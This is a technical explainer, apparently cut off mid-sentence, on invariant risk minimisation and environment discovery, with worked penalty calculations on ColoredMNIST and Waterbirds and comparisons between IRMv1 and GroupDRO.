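# Environment discovery and optimisation in invariant risk minimisation: comparing methods with ground-truth group labels

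## Spurious features, environments and groups

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models to keep working when the data change. It favours features whose relation to the label is the same in every part of the training data over features that predict better in some parts than in others. The method therefore needs training data divided into parts, called environments, but most datasets come without this division. Several later methods infer a division from the data and then train on it. If the final accuracy is low, either the division or the training may have been poor. Giving every method the true division is one way to tell which.

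The usual example of the underlying problem is Waterbirds, an image dataset introduced by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs along their recorded outlines and pasted them onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The task is to identify the class of bird, but a model can classify 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone.

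Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a later paper on the same kind of failure, lists the counts for all four combinations of bird and background, and the shares are calculated from those counts.

| Combination | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
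| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

Some papers assign these counts to the wrong groups. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) swaps both the bird class and the background, listing waterbirds on water as 73% of the data, landbirds on land as 22%, waterbirds on land as 4% and landbirds on water as 1%. An earlier paper, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), also reverses the class totals, giving 1,113 landbirds and 3,682 waterbirds. The dataset's creators identify the 56 images as waterbirds on land, so the swap is probably an error that later papers copied.

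Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on these images in the ordinary way. Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. The network classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set, but 60.0% on waterbirds on land. The 60.0% is its worst-group accuracy, meaning its test accuracy on the combination of class and background where it does worst.

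This failure barely lowers the average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues weight the test average by each combination's share of the training set, so a model that misclassifies 40% of the waterbirds on land loses less than half a percentage point. The network had also learned something about the birds, since a rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on waterbirds on land. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM after one pass through the data, the network came close to that rule, scoring 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group.

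The background in Waterbirds is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can change at test time. The bird's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in all environments of interest. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced IRM, explains the difference with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% of the pictures from the other. The link between cows and pasture is strong in both countries but varies between them, while cows look the same in both. ERM pools the photographs, so it cannot use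 this variation to identify pasture as a spurious feature.

### ColoredMNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the cow example into a dataset with exact numbers. It starts from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale, and changes each image in a few steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get a preliminary label of 0, and digits 5 to 9 a preliminary label of 1.
2. With probability 25%, the label flips. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
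3. The image gets a colour that agrees with the final label (green for 0, red for 1) with a probability that depends on the environment: 80% in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

The flipped labels limit a predictor that uses shape alone to 75% accuracy in every environment. A predictor that uses colour alone scores 80% and 90% in the training environments (85% on the pooled data if they are equal in size), but 10% at test.

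ERM fails at test even when it can use both features. When colour and shape indicate the same label, it doesn't matter which one the model follows. When they conflict, the chance that colour is right is proportional to 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.21, and the chance that shape is right is proportional to 0.15 × 0.75 ≈ 0.11, so the best rule for the pooled data always follows colour. The experimental results were close to what this arithmetic predicts. A simple neural network trained with ERM scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% at test. The excess over 85% presumably comes from memorised training images. The same kind of network, given only greyscale images, scored 73.0% at test.

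The label noise makes the task hard. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly and ERM would gain little from using colour. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, varied the noise and found that ERM did well when fewer than 10% of labels were flipped, because shape was then the better predictor in training.

A feature $\phi(x)$ is invariant when $P(y \mid \phi(x)=h)$ is the same in every environment for each value $h$ that the feature can take. With the two classes equal in size, 75% of images of high digits have label 1 in both training environments, and shape is invariant. Colour is not invariant, because the share of red images with label 1 is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, even though label 1 is the most likely label for a red image in both. IRM is an attempt to train for invariance.

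### Environments, groups and the majority/minority split

Papers in this field often use one word for several kinds of division. ColoredMNIST contains all of them at once. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) gives each training environment 25,000 images; if the classes are equal in size, the expected counts are these:

| Label and colour | Environment with 80% agreement | Environment with 90% agreement | Colour and label |
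|---|---|---|---|
| 0, green | 10,000 | 11,250 | agree |
| 0, red | 2,500 | 1,250 | disagree |
| 1, red | 10,000 | 11,250 | agree |
| 1, green | 2,500 | 1,250 | disagree |

Each column is an environment, a part of the data with its own distribution. The spurious feature may be more reliable in some environments than in others. Each environment here contains both labels and both colours.

A group consists of all the examples that share a class label and a value of some recorded attribute, here the colour. Every example in a group has the same label, so a single group provides no information about how any feature relates to the label.

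The majority/minority split is based on the last column. The majority is the 42,500 images whose colour agrees with their label, and the minority is the 7,500 whose colour disagrees. In Waterbirds, the minority is the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses the same split for Waterbirds.

Groups and environments fit together in a simple way. Write $P_g$ for the distribution of examples within group $g$. In ColoredMNIST an environment $e$ is then a mixture

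$$P_e = \sum_g q_g^e\, P_g,$$

where the weights $q_g^e$ add up to one. The distributions $P_g$ do not change between environments. Only the weights do: in the order of the table, they are 0.40, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10 in one training environment, 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05 in the other, and 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.45 at test.

The score also depends on whether the data are divided into environments or groups. The colour rule scores 10% in the test environment, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it misclassifies every image in the two minority groups. The shape rule scores 75% on both measures.

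Group labels make it possible to target worst-group accuracy directly. GroupDRO, the training method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, replaces the average loss of ERM with the average loss of the labelled group where it is highest, $\min_\theta \max_g \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss and scales each model update by the group weights.

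The loose vocabulary is easiest to see in three papers that use bird photographs. Pezeshki and colleagues use "environment" for the background, land or water, and "group" for a combination of class and environment. Creager and colleagues infer two "environments" that are close to a majority/minority split, with mostly birds on their usual background in one and mostly birds on the opposite background in the other. They state in a footnote that they use "domains", "environments" and "groups" interchangeably. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) builds two training environments that differ in the correlation between bird class and background, which is the sense Arjovsky and colleagues had in mind.

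This distinction matters because the labels carry different information. Class labels are always known in training, so anyone who also has the majority/minority split of ColoredMNIST can recover all four groups. For example, a minority image with label 0 must be red. With environment labels, one can tell that colour and label disagree twice as often in one half of the data as in the other, but not which images disagree. A method that receives "the true labels" may therefore have much more or less information than the method it is compared with, depending on which labels they are.

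The term "minority" can also be ambiguous. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) defines the minority groups as the smallest ones and describes them as the ones that conflict with the spurious correlation. Both descriptions pick out the same images in Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST, but not in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that researchers use for predicting whether hair is blond, with gender as the spurious attribute. *SAGE* (2026) lists 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men in the training set, and marks only the blond men as a minority. If one pairs women with blond hair and men with other colours, the non-blond women also conflict with the correlation, yet they are the largest group. Splitting the data by whether the attribute agrees with the label is clear-cut only where each value of the attribute goes mostly with a different label.

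### Finding a division and training on it

Learning a model that ignores the spurious features in a pooled dataset requires finding a division of the data that exposes those features, then using that division effectively in training. Finding the division without environment labels is called environment discovery. The optimisation stage is training on a fixed division, whether given or inferred, with IRM, GroupDRO or a similar objective. Creager and colleagues build their method in these two steps, and Pezeshki and colleagues describe the field in the same way, as a "phase-1" and a "phase-2".

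Most papers report one accuracy figure for environment discovery and optimisation together. Researchers can test optimisation by itself using ground-truth labels, which the makers of a dataset recorded or people added by hand. A method that is given such labels when its intended users would not have them is called an oracle.

Sagawa and colleagues' results on CelebA show that training can fail badly even with the correct groups. They gave GroupDRO the correct four groups and trained it with standard settings, and its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as ERM's. The network had fitted nearly every training image, so the loss was close to zero in all four groups and the worst group's loss provided almost no training signal. A much stronger penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, and GroupDRO with the same groups then reached 86.7%. ERM with that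 penalty reached 37.8%.

They also tested a less exact division, replacing gender with whether the person wears lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, for 64 groups in all. With the strong penalty, GroupDRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups. On this dataset, the inexact division lowered worst-group accuracy by about 8 percentage points, while poor regularisation with an exact division lowered it by about 46. However, wearing lipstick is closely linked to gender, and a division with a weaker link to the spurious attribute could lower accuracy far more.

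## How invariant risk minimisation uses environment labels

IRM needs environment labels to compare how a feature relates to the class label in different environments, whereas GroupDRO needs them to identify where the loss is high. The environment label only determines which training examples the method averages together. It is never an input to the model, which has to classify new images without it.

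### The two-level problem

Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is $w \circ \Phi$. Its average loss in environment $e$ is

$$R^e(w\circ\Phi) = \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i\,:\,e_i=e}\ell\big(w(\Phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big),$$

where $e_i$ is the environment label of example $i$ and $n_e$ is the number of examples in environment $e$. The label enters IRM through this average. The full problem is

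$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The environment label appears in both the sum and the constraint, but it matters far more in the constraint, which requires the same classifier $w$ to be optimal in each environment separately. It has little effect on the sum because, if the environments are equal in size, the sum is just a multiple of the average loss that ERM minimises.

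In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) rewrite the constraint as a set of inequalities, $R^e(w\circ\Phi)\le R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)$ for every alternative classifier $\bar w$ and every environment $e$. The inequalities mean that replacing the shared classifier $w$ with a different one would not lower the loss in any environment. They treat this as an equilibrium in a game with one player per environment. Their algorithm gives each environment its own classifier, averages the classifiers to make predictions, and uses the environment labels to decide which examples update which classifier.

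Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small regression. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the target is $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect is $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$ with noise variance 1. In one environment $\sigma^2$ is 10 and in the other it is 20. Their formulas give these best coefficients for predicting $Y$:

| Features kept | Best coefficients, $\sigma^2=10$ | Best coefficients, $\sigma^2=20$ |
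|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the first row satisfies the constraint. ERM would keep both features and put most of the weight on $X_2$, which tracks $Y$ much more closely than $X_1$ does. A representation that discards both features also satisfies the constraint, since the best prediction is then zero in both environments, but its high loss rules it out.

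### The invariance condition

One classifier can be optimal in every environment only if the environments agree on what each feature value means. With square loss, the best prediction for a feature value $h$ is the average label of the examples that have that value. With logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes, it is the log-odds of the label, which the average label also determines. A shared optimal classifier therefore exists exactly when

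$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\ e] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\ e']$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$ and every value $h$ that occurs in both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* For two classes, the condition is the same as the definition of an invariant feature.

The invariance condition constrains the representation only when environments are labelled. Without $e$ and $e'$, the two sides of the equation are the same number, so every representation satisfies it.

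Kamath and colleagues reduce ColoredMNIST to two bits to see which representations meet the condition. One bit is the label that the digit's shape indicates and the other is the label that its colour indicates, with labels coded as −1 and +1. There are four possible inputs, and a representation sorts them into bins. Of the 15 ways to sort them, only three meet the condition: putting all the inputs in one bin, sorting them by shape, and sorting them by whether shape and colour agree. The third depends on colour, but the average label is zero in both of its bins, so it leads to the same useless constant prediction as a single bin. Sorting by shape is the only useful option, and it has the lowest loss of the three.

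### IRMv1 and the frozen classifier

Solving the two-level problem directly is hard. To check a single candidate for $\Phi$, one has to find the best classifier in each environment, and $\Phi$ changes at every training step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty. The result, IRMv1, is the version that most people mean when they say they trained a model with IRM:

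$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\left[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1.0}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the entire predictor. In a two-class task, it outputs one number, whose sign gives the class and whose size gives the confidence. The first term is the average loss in environment $e$. In the second term, $w$ multiplies the output and stays at 1.0 throughout training.

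The derivative measures whether scaling all the outputs up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$. If it is positive, a smaller multiplier would lower the loss, so the predictor is overconfident in that environment. If it is negative, the predictor is underconfident. If it is zero, 1.0 is already the best multiplier. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The derivative has to be squared separately in each environment. A predictor can be overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another, and averaging the derivatives before squaring would let the two errors cancel.

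Arjovsky and colleagues ruled out two alternatives before deciding to include a classifier and leave it untrained.

The first penalty was the squared distance between the best classifier in each environment and the shared one. In the regression example, suppose the representation keeps $X_1$ and multiplies $X_2$ by a small number $c$. The best classifier undoes the shrinking with a weight proportional to $1/c$, so the penalty grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. The penalty drops to zero at exactly $c=0$, the solution IRM is meant to find, but gradient descent cannot find a minimum like that. A penalty based on the derivative of the loss avoids the problem because it changes smoothly with $c$.

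The second alternative was to use the derivative but train $w$ as well. Training could then shrink the penalty towards zero without making the predictor any more invariant. For example, dividing the output of $\Phi$ by 10 and multiplying $w$ by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes the derivative 10 times smaller and the squared penalty 100 times smaller. Fixing $w$ prevents this, and $\Phi$ can learn any scaling that $w$ would have supplied. Any non-zero constant would work, but with 1.0 the output of $\Phi$ is the prediction itself.

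A single number is enough as the classifier when the loss is convex and the predictor is linear, with coefficient vector $v$. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that $v$ splits into a representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment exactly when $v^\top\nabla R^e(v)=0$ for every environment $e$. The left-hand side is the derivative of the loss in environment $e$ with respect to a multiplier on $v$, and IRMv1 penalises this derivative.

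For non-linear predictors, the penalty is a weaker test than the invariance condition. It checks one number per environment, whereas the condition compares the environments at every feature value. Kamath and colleagues show that every predictor that meets the condition has zero penalty, but so do some predictors that rely on the spurious feature.

Freezing the classifier may also matter less in practice than the loophole suggests. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared IRMv1 with IRMv0, their version that also trains the classifier. On ColoredMNIST, IRMv1 reached 67.1% accuracy and IRMv0 65.4% when each training step used all 50,000 images. With small batches, the gap almost disappeared, at 68.3% and 68.4%.

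Estimating the penalty from small batches also requires environment labels. The penalty is the square of an average derivative, so squaring the derivative from one batch would overestimate it, because the noise in the batch gets squared too. Arjovsky and colleagues instead draw two random batches from the same environment and multiply their derivatives, which gives the right value on average. Their sample code splits each environment's examples into two halves and multiplies the derivatives of the halves.

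### The penalty on colour and shape

The two-bit version of ColoredMNIST is simple enough to calculate the penalty by hand. Take a predictor that looks at one feature and outputs $+c$ or $-c$, and suppose its sign agrees with the label with probability $p$ in some environment. With a multiplier $w$ on the output, the average logistic loss is

$$R(w) = p\,\log(1+e^{-wc}) + (1-p)\,\log(1+e^{wc}).$$

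Write $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the sigmoid function, which turns an output into a probability. Differentiating gives

$$R'(w) = -p\,c\,\big(1-s(wc)\big) + (1-p)\,c\,s(wc) = c\,\big(s(wc)-p\big),$$

and at $w=1$ the derivative is $c\,(s(c)-p)$. The term $s(c)$ is the predictor's confidence and $p$ is how often it is right, so the derivative is zero when the two are equal (or when $c=0$ and the predictor always outputs zero).

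For colour, $p$ is 0.80 and 0.90 in the two training environments and 0.85 in the pooled data. The $c$ with the lowest pooled loss satisfies $s(c)=0.85$, so $c=\log(0.85/0.15)\approx 1.735$. The derivatives in the two environments are then

$$1.735\times(0.85-0.80)\approx +0.087 \quad\text{and}\quad 1.735\times(0.85-0.90)\approx -0.087.$$

The squares add up to about 0.015. The colour predictor is 85% confident everywhere, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The best multiplier is about 0.80 in the first and 1.27 in the second, so no single value is best for both.

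For shape, $p$ is 0.75 in both environments, so the best $c$ is $\log 3\approx 1.099$, which gives a confidence of 75%. The derivative is zero in both environments.

The same calculation works for the predictor ERM would learn, which uses both features. When the features agree, it outputs 2.833 in the direction they indicate, and when they conflict, it outputs 0.636 in the direction the colour indicates.

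| Predictor | Average loss | Derivative, 80% environment | Derivative, 90% environment | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape (ERM) | 0.354 | +0.058 | −0.058 | 0.0067 |
| Colour only | 0.423 | +0.087 | −0.087 | 0.0150 |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always zero | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two environments are enough here to reveal that a predictor relies on colour. For one feature, the derivative $c\,(s(c)-p)$ is a straight-line function of $p$. Kamath and colleagues show that for any predictor in the two-bit problem, the derivative is also a straight-line function of how often colour agrees with the label. A straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere, so a predictor with no penalty at 80% and 90% would also have none at 10%, the rate in the test environment. With only one environment, the right choice of $c$ can make the derivative zero for a colour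 predictor.

### The same data without labels

Suppose the 50,000 training images are pooled into a single environment, in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. The colour predictor's derivative is then $1.735\times(0.85-0.85)=0$, so its penalty is zero. The shape predictor's penalty is also zero, so the two differ only in average loss, which is lower for colour. Raising $\lambda$ does not help, because it multiplies zero in both cases.

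On any dataset, a predictor that minimises the pooled loss cannot improve by scaling its output, so the derivative of the pooled loss with respect to that scale is zero. With one environment, a sufficiently flexible model trained with IRMv1 therefore has the same best solution as one trained with ERM.

Splitting the pool at random doesn't restore the information. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the images in each half, apart from sampling error, so the expected derivative is zero in both. With 25,000 images in each half, chance differences would give the colour predictor a penalty of about 0.000015, a thousandth of its penalty in the true environments. The shape predictor would get a penalty of about 0.000009, so the random split provides almost no basis for choosing between the two predictors.

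Arjovsky and colleagues point out that dataset makers often destroy this information. The digits in MNIST came from an older collection in which different people wrote under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes test accuracy easier to interpret, but it discards information about which features are stable from one writer to another.

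The spurious relation must also vary across the environments while the useful one stays the same, and many ways of splitting the same images do not meet both conditions.

### The penalty weight

With the true environments, the choice between colour and shape depends on $\lambda$. The summed loss over the two environments is 0.845 for colour and 1.125 for shape. The colour predictor also has a penalty of $0.015\lambda$, so shape has the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. The ERM predictor has both a lower loss and a smaller penalty than colour alone, so shape has a lower total than ERM only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 62.

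Even then, the best predictor uses colour a little. Shifting the shape predictor slightly towards colour lowers the loss in proportion to the size of the shift, but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square. A small enough shift therefore lowers the total for any finite $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$, IRMv1 is the same as ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows the solution approaches one with zero penalty.

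In practice, researchers use very large penalty weights. The sample code by Arjovsky and colleagues multiplies the average loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unchanged, which is equivalent to $\lambda=100{,}000$. Such large weights are risky on finite data because sampling noise gives even the shape predictor a small penalty, which the weight then multiplies.

In the ColoredMNIST experiment, the network trained with IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy in the training environments and 66.9% at test, compared with 87.4% and 17.1% for ERM. A predictor that used shape alone would score about the same in both, so the IRMv1 network probably still relied partly on colour. Its test accuracy was nevertheless fairly close to the 73.0% reached by the network given only greyscale images.

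The 66.9% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the test environment was used to choose the IRMv1 settings. According to Kamath and colleagues, the settings came from a random search that selected the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. Choosing $\lambda$ without the test environment is difficult, because a larger $\lambda$ usually lowers accuracy on data like the training data. Choosing it by accuracy on held-out images from the training pool would therefore favour a value near zero. Kamath and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was no known principled way to choose $\lambda$.

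### How GroupDRO uses labels differently

GroupDRO uses the labels only to find the largest loss. It does not test whether a feature's relation to the label is stable.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a predictor that minimises the largest loss is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the losses, meaning a point where the average has zero slope. The labels thus change how much each example counts, but the model can still use any feature that predicts well under the new weights. Sagawa and colleagues add that a stationary point need not be a minimum when the model is a neural network, so fixed weights cannot always replace GroupDRO. In their experiments, sampling all groups with equal frequency gave 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, while GroupDRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%.

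On ColoredMNIST, GroupDRO's performance depends heavily on which labels it receives. Suppose the labels mark the two training environments. A colour predictor with 80% confidence has a loss of 0.50 in the first environment and 0.36 in the second, while a shape predictor has a loss of 0.56 in both. The largest loss is lower for colour, so GroupDRO would choose colour and fail at test, even though IRM can find shape with the same labels.

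Now suppose GroupDRO is trained on the four groups defined by label and colour. Any predictor that uses colour alone has a loss of at least 0.69 in one of the groups, because for each colour it must give one of the two labels a probability of at most 0.5. A predictor that uses shape alone has a loss of 0.56 in all four groups. No predictor can do better in the worst group, since colour provides no information about the label in an equal mixture of the four groups. GroupDRO would therefore learn to use shape.

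The difference arises from which test sets can be formed by mixing the labelled parts. Ahuja and colleagues note that robust optimisation, the family of methods that includes GroupDRO, assumes that the test distribution is such a mixture. Mixing the two training environments can only produce data in which colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time, but in the test environment they agree only 10% of the time. Mixing the four groups can produce any rate of agreement from 0% to 100%. IRM can handle a test environment outside the range of its training environments, provided the relation it found to be stable also holds there.

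High loss can also be unrelated to spurious features. In the regression example, predicting $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ gives a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, although the relation is the same in both. The extra error is noise that no predictor based on $X_1$ could remove. A worst-case objective would concentrate on the noisier environment, whereas the IRMv1 penalty is zero in both. Arjovsky and colleagues mention that subtracting a baseline from each environment's loss can keep noisy environments from dominating, but someone then has to choose the baselines.

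The four groups that work well for GroupDRO do not work for IRM in its original form. Each group contains only one label, so the average label is +1 in two groups and −1 in the other two, whatever features the representation keeps. No representation, not even one based on the digit's shape, can therefore meet the invariance condition across all four groups.

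## Which divisions of the data make invariance learnable

The original ColoredMNIST environments differ only slightly in how often colour agrees with the label, so the colour predictor's penalty is 0.015. Other divisions of the same 50,000 images can raise that penalty more than a hundredfold, or make shape look like the spurious feature.

### The same images divided differently

Take the majority/minority split, with the 42,500 images whose colour agrees with their label in one environment and the other 7,500 in the second. A colour predictor is always right in the majority and always wrong in the minority, but its confidence is 85% in both. Its derivatives are

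$$1.735\times(0.85-1)\approx -0.260 \quad\text{and}\quad 1.735\times(0.85-0)\approx +1.474,$$

and their squares add up to about 2.24. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images in both parts, because the label flips do not depend on colour, so the shape predictor's penalty is still zero.

The penalty of the ERM predictor, which uses both features, rises from 0.0067 to 0.99, the same factor of about 149. The factor is the same because both derivatives are linear in how often colour agrees with the label, and both are zero at 85% agreement. The original environments lie 5 percentage points either side of 85%, while the majority and minority lie 15 and 85 points away.

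The table compares five divisions of the pooled images. The penalties are for the colour predictor and the shape predictor with the lowest pooled loss. The "gap" is how much the share of images with label 1 differs between two parts of a division, counting only images with the same colour or only images with digits from the same half (0 to 4 or 5 to 9). For the division into four cells, the gap is the largest such difference between any two cells.

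| Division | Colour penalty | Shape penalty | Colour gap | Shape gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environments | 0.015 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Whether colour agrees with the label | 2.24 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether shape agrees with the label | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| Label 0 or label 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four cells of label and colour | 4.48 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third row swaps the roles of shape and colour in the second. If the division depends on whether shape agrees with the label, colour has the stable relation to the label, and IRM would learn to use colour. The IRM objective favours shape only if the division makes shape the stable feature.

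Because IRMv1 sums the average losses of the environments, the majority/minority split also gives each minority image 5.7 times the weight of a majority image. With these weights, colour agrees with the label exactly half the time and doesn't help predict it. The shape predictor then has the lowest summed loss even when $\lambda$ is zero, so a gain from this division may come from the weights and not from the penalty. If every image had the same weight in the loss, only the penalty could favour the shape predictor, but a small penalty weight would be enough. The shape predictor would have a lower total of loss and penalty than the ERM predictor once the penalty weight exceeded about 0.21, compared with about 31 for the original environments.

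Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, trained IRM on the majority/minority split of a ColoredMNIST variant with 20% of the labels flipped, so a classifier using only shape can score at most 80%. The IRM network scored 77.8% when colour agreed with the label in 90% of the test images, 76.8% at 50% and 75.2% at 10%. Over the same range, ERM fell from 88.4% to 21.7%. The IRM network therefore seems to have relied very little on colour. The comparison omits IRM trained on the original environments, so it is unclear how much of this robustness comes from the sharper split.

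### The largest possible violation

Proposition 1 of Creager and colleagues gives a general reason why this split works well. Let $z$ be a binary spurious feature and $y$ a binary label. The proposition states that, for a representation containing only $z$, no division violates the invariance condition more than the one with $y=z$ in one environment and $y\neq z$ in the other. It also states, conversely, that if environments differ in how often $z$ agrees with $y$, a model that relies only on $z$ violates the condition the most.

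The proof measures the violation by what they call the sufficiency gap,

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid z,e_1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid z,e_2]\,\big|\,\Big],$$

with labels coded as 0 and 1. An average label lies between 0 and 1, so $\Delta$ cannot exceed 1. In ColoredMNIST, every red image in the majority has label 1 and every red image in the minority has label 0, and for green images it is the other way round. The gap is therefore 1, the maximum. In the original environments, it is only 0.1. For the converse, the proof covers environments split exactly by agreement, which is narrower than the proposition's wording.

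Creager and colleagues point out that putting all images with label 1 in one environment and all images with label 0 in the other also reaches the maximum, whatever features the representation contains. But that division gives shape a gap of 1 as well, so it does not separate shape from colour. A good division has to violate the condition for the spurious feature and satisfy it for the invariant one.

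Huang and colleagues use two conditions from earlier work that state both halves. With $H$ for conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once other quantities are known, they are

$$H(Y\mid X_{\text{inv}},E)=H(Y\mid X_{\text{inv}}) \quad\text{and}\quad H(Y\mid X_{\text{sp}},E)<H(Y\mid X_{\text{sp}}).$$

For invariance to be learnable, the environment $E$ must give no further information about the class label when the invariant features $X_{\text{inv}}$ are known, but some further information when the spurious features $X_{\text{sp}}$ are known. In the pooled ColoredMNIST data, 0.610 bits of uncertainty about the class label remain when the colour, which is the spurious feature, is known. Adding the original environment label lowers this to 0.595 bits, and adding the majority/minority label instead lowers it to zero. Neither reduces the 0.811 bits that remain when the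 shape, which is the invariant feature, is known. Dividing the data by class label fails the first condition because it removes all uncertainty, whichever features are known.

Experiments confirm that dividing the data by label is useless. Huang and colleagues' method for inferring environments includes a term that keeps the environments independent of the label. They tested it on census records in which race and sex predict income in the training data, but that relation reverses in the test data. With the term, IRM on the inferred environments reached 77.5% accuracy. Without it, the environments depended only on the label, and accuracy fell to 41.3%, about the same as ERM's 40.7%.

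### Single-class groups and the scalar penalty

In the last two rows of the table, shape has a gap of 1 but a penalty of zero. Each part of these two divisions contains only one class, so no representation can meet the full invariance condition. The IRMv1 penalty does not detect this because it tests only a single multiplier.

Take the cell of red images with label 1. The shape predictor outputs +1.099 for the 75% of images with high digits and −1.099 for the 25% with low digits. Their contributions to the derivative are

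$$0.75\times 1.099\times(0.75-1)\approx -0.206 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.25\times(-1.099)\times(0.25-1)\approx +0.206.$$

The predictor is underconfident about label 1 on the high digits and wrong on the low ones. A larger multiplier would help on the high digits and hurt equally on the low ones, so the derivative is zero. A classifier that could treat high and low digits separately would output label 1 for both. This is another example of the gap Kamath and colleagues found between the penalty and the full condition.

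The cancellation is exact only because the classes are equally large and shape is equally reliable for both. If shape instead indicated the right label for 85% of the images with label 1 but only 65% of those with label 0, the best shape predictor would output 0.887 for high digits and −1.466 for low ones. Its derivative would be about −0.041 in the two cells with label 1 and +0.041 in the two with label 0, giving a penalty of 0.0068, about the same as the ERM predictor's in the original environments. IRMv1 would then penalise the feature it is meant to keep. The majority/minority split avoids this problem because each part contains equal numbers of both labels, so the two errors cancel.

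Unequal class sizes have a similar effect, and Waterbirds has more than three landbirds for each waterbird. A zero penalty for shape in the four cells of ColoredMNIST is therefore weak evidence that IRMv1 can safely use single-class groups on other datasets.

The same cancellation complicates a claim by Creager and colleagues that splitting by class label also maximises the IRMv1 penalty. They sort examples into bins by the model's output and square each bin's contribution separately, so the contributions cannot cancel. The actual penalty adds the contributions before squaring, and when ColoredMNIST is split by label, the total is zero for both colour and shape.

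### Exposing every spurious correlation

The cases so far have had only one spurious feature. Chen, Xiong and colleagues, in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022), derive two necessary criteria that also apply when there are several. They assume that the spurious and invariant features are independent among examples with the same label, as colour and shape are in ColoredMNIST, and that the division depends only on the spurious features and the label. They call the parts of any such division "groups", even when a part contains several classes.

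Their falsity exposure criterion rules out spurious information whose relation to the label is the same in all groups. Let $h(X_{\text{sp}})$ be any function of the spurious features. If

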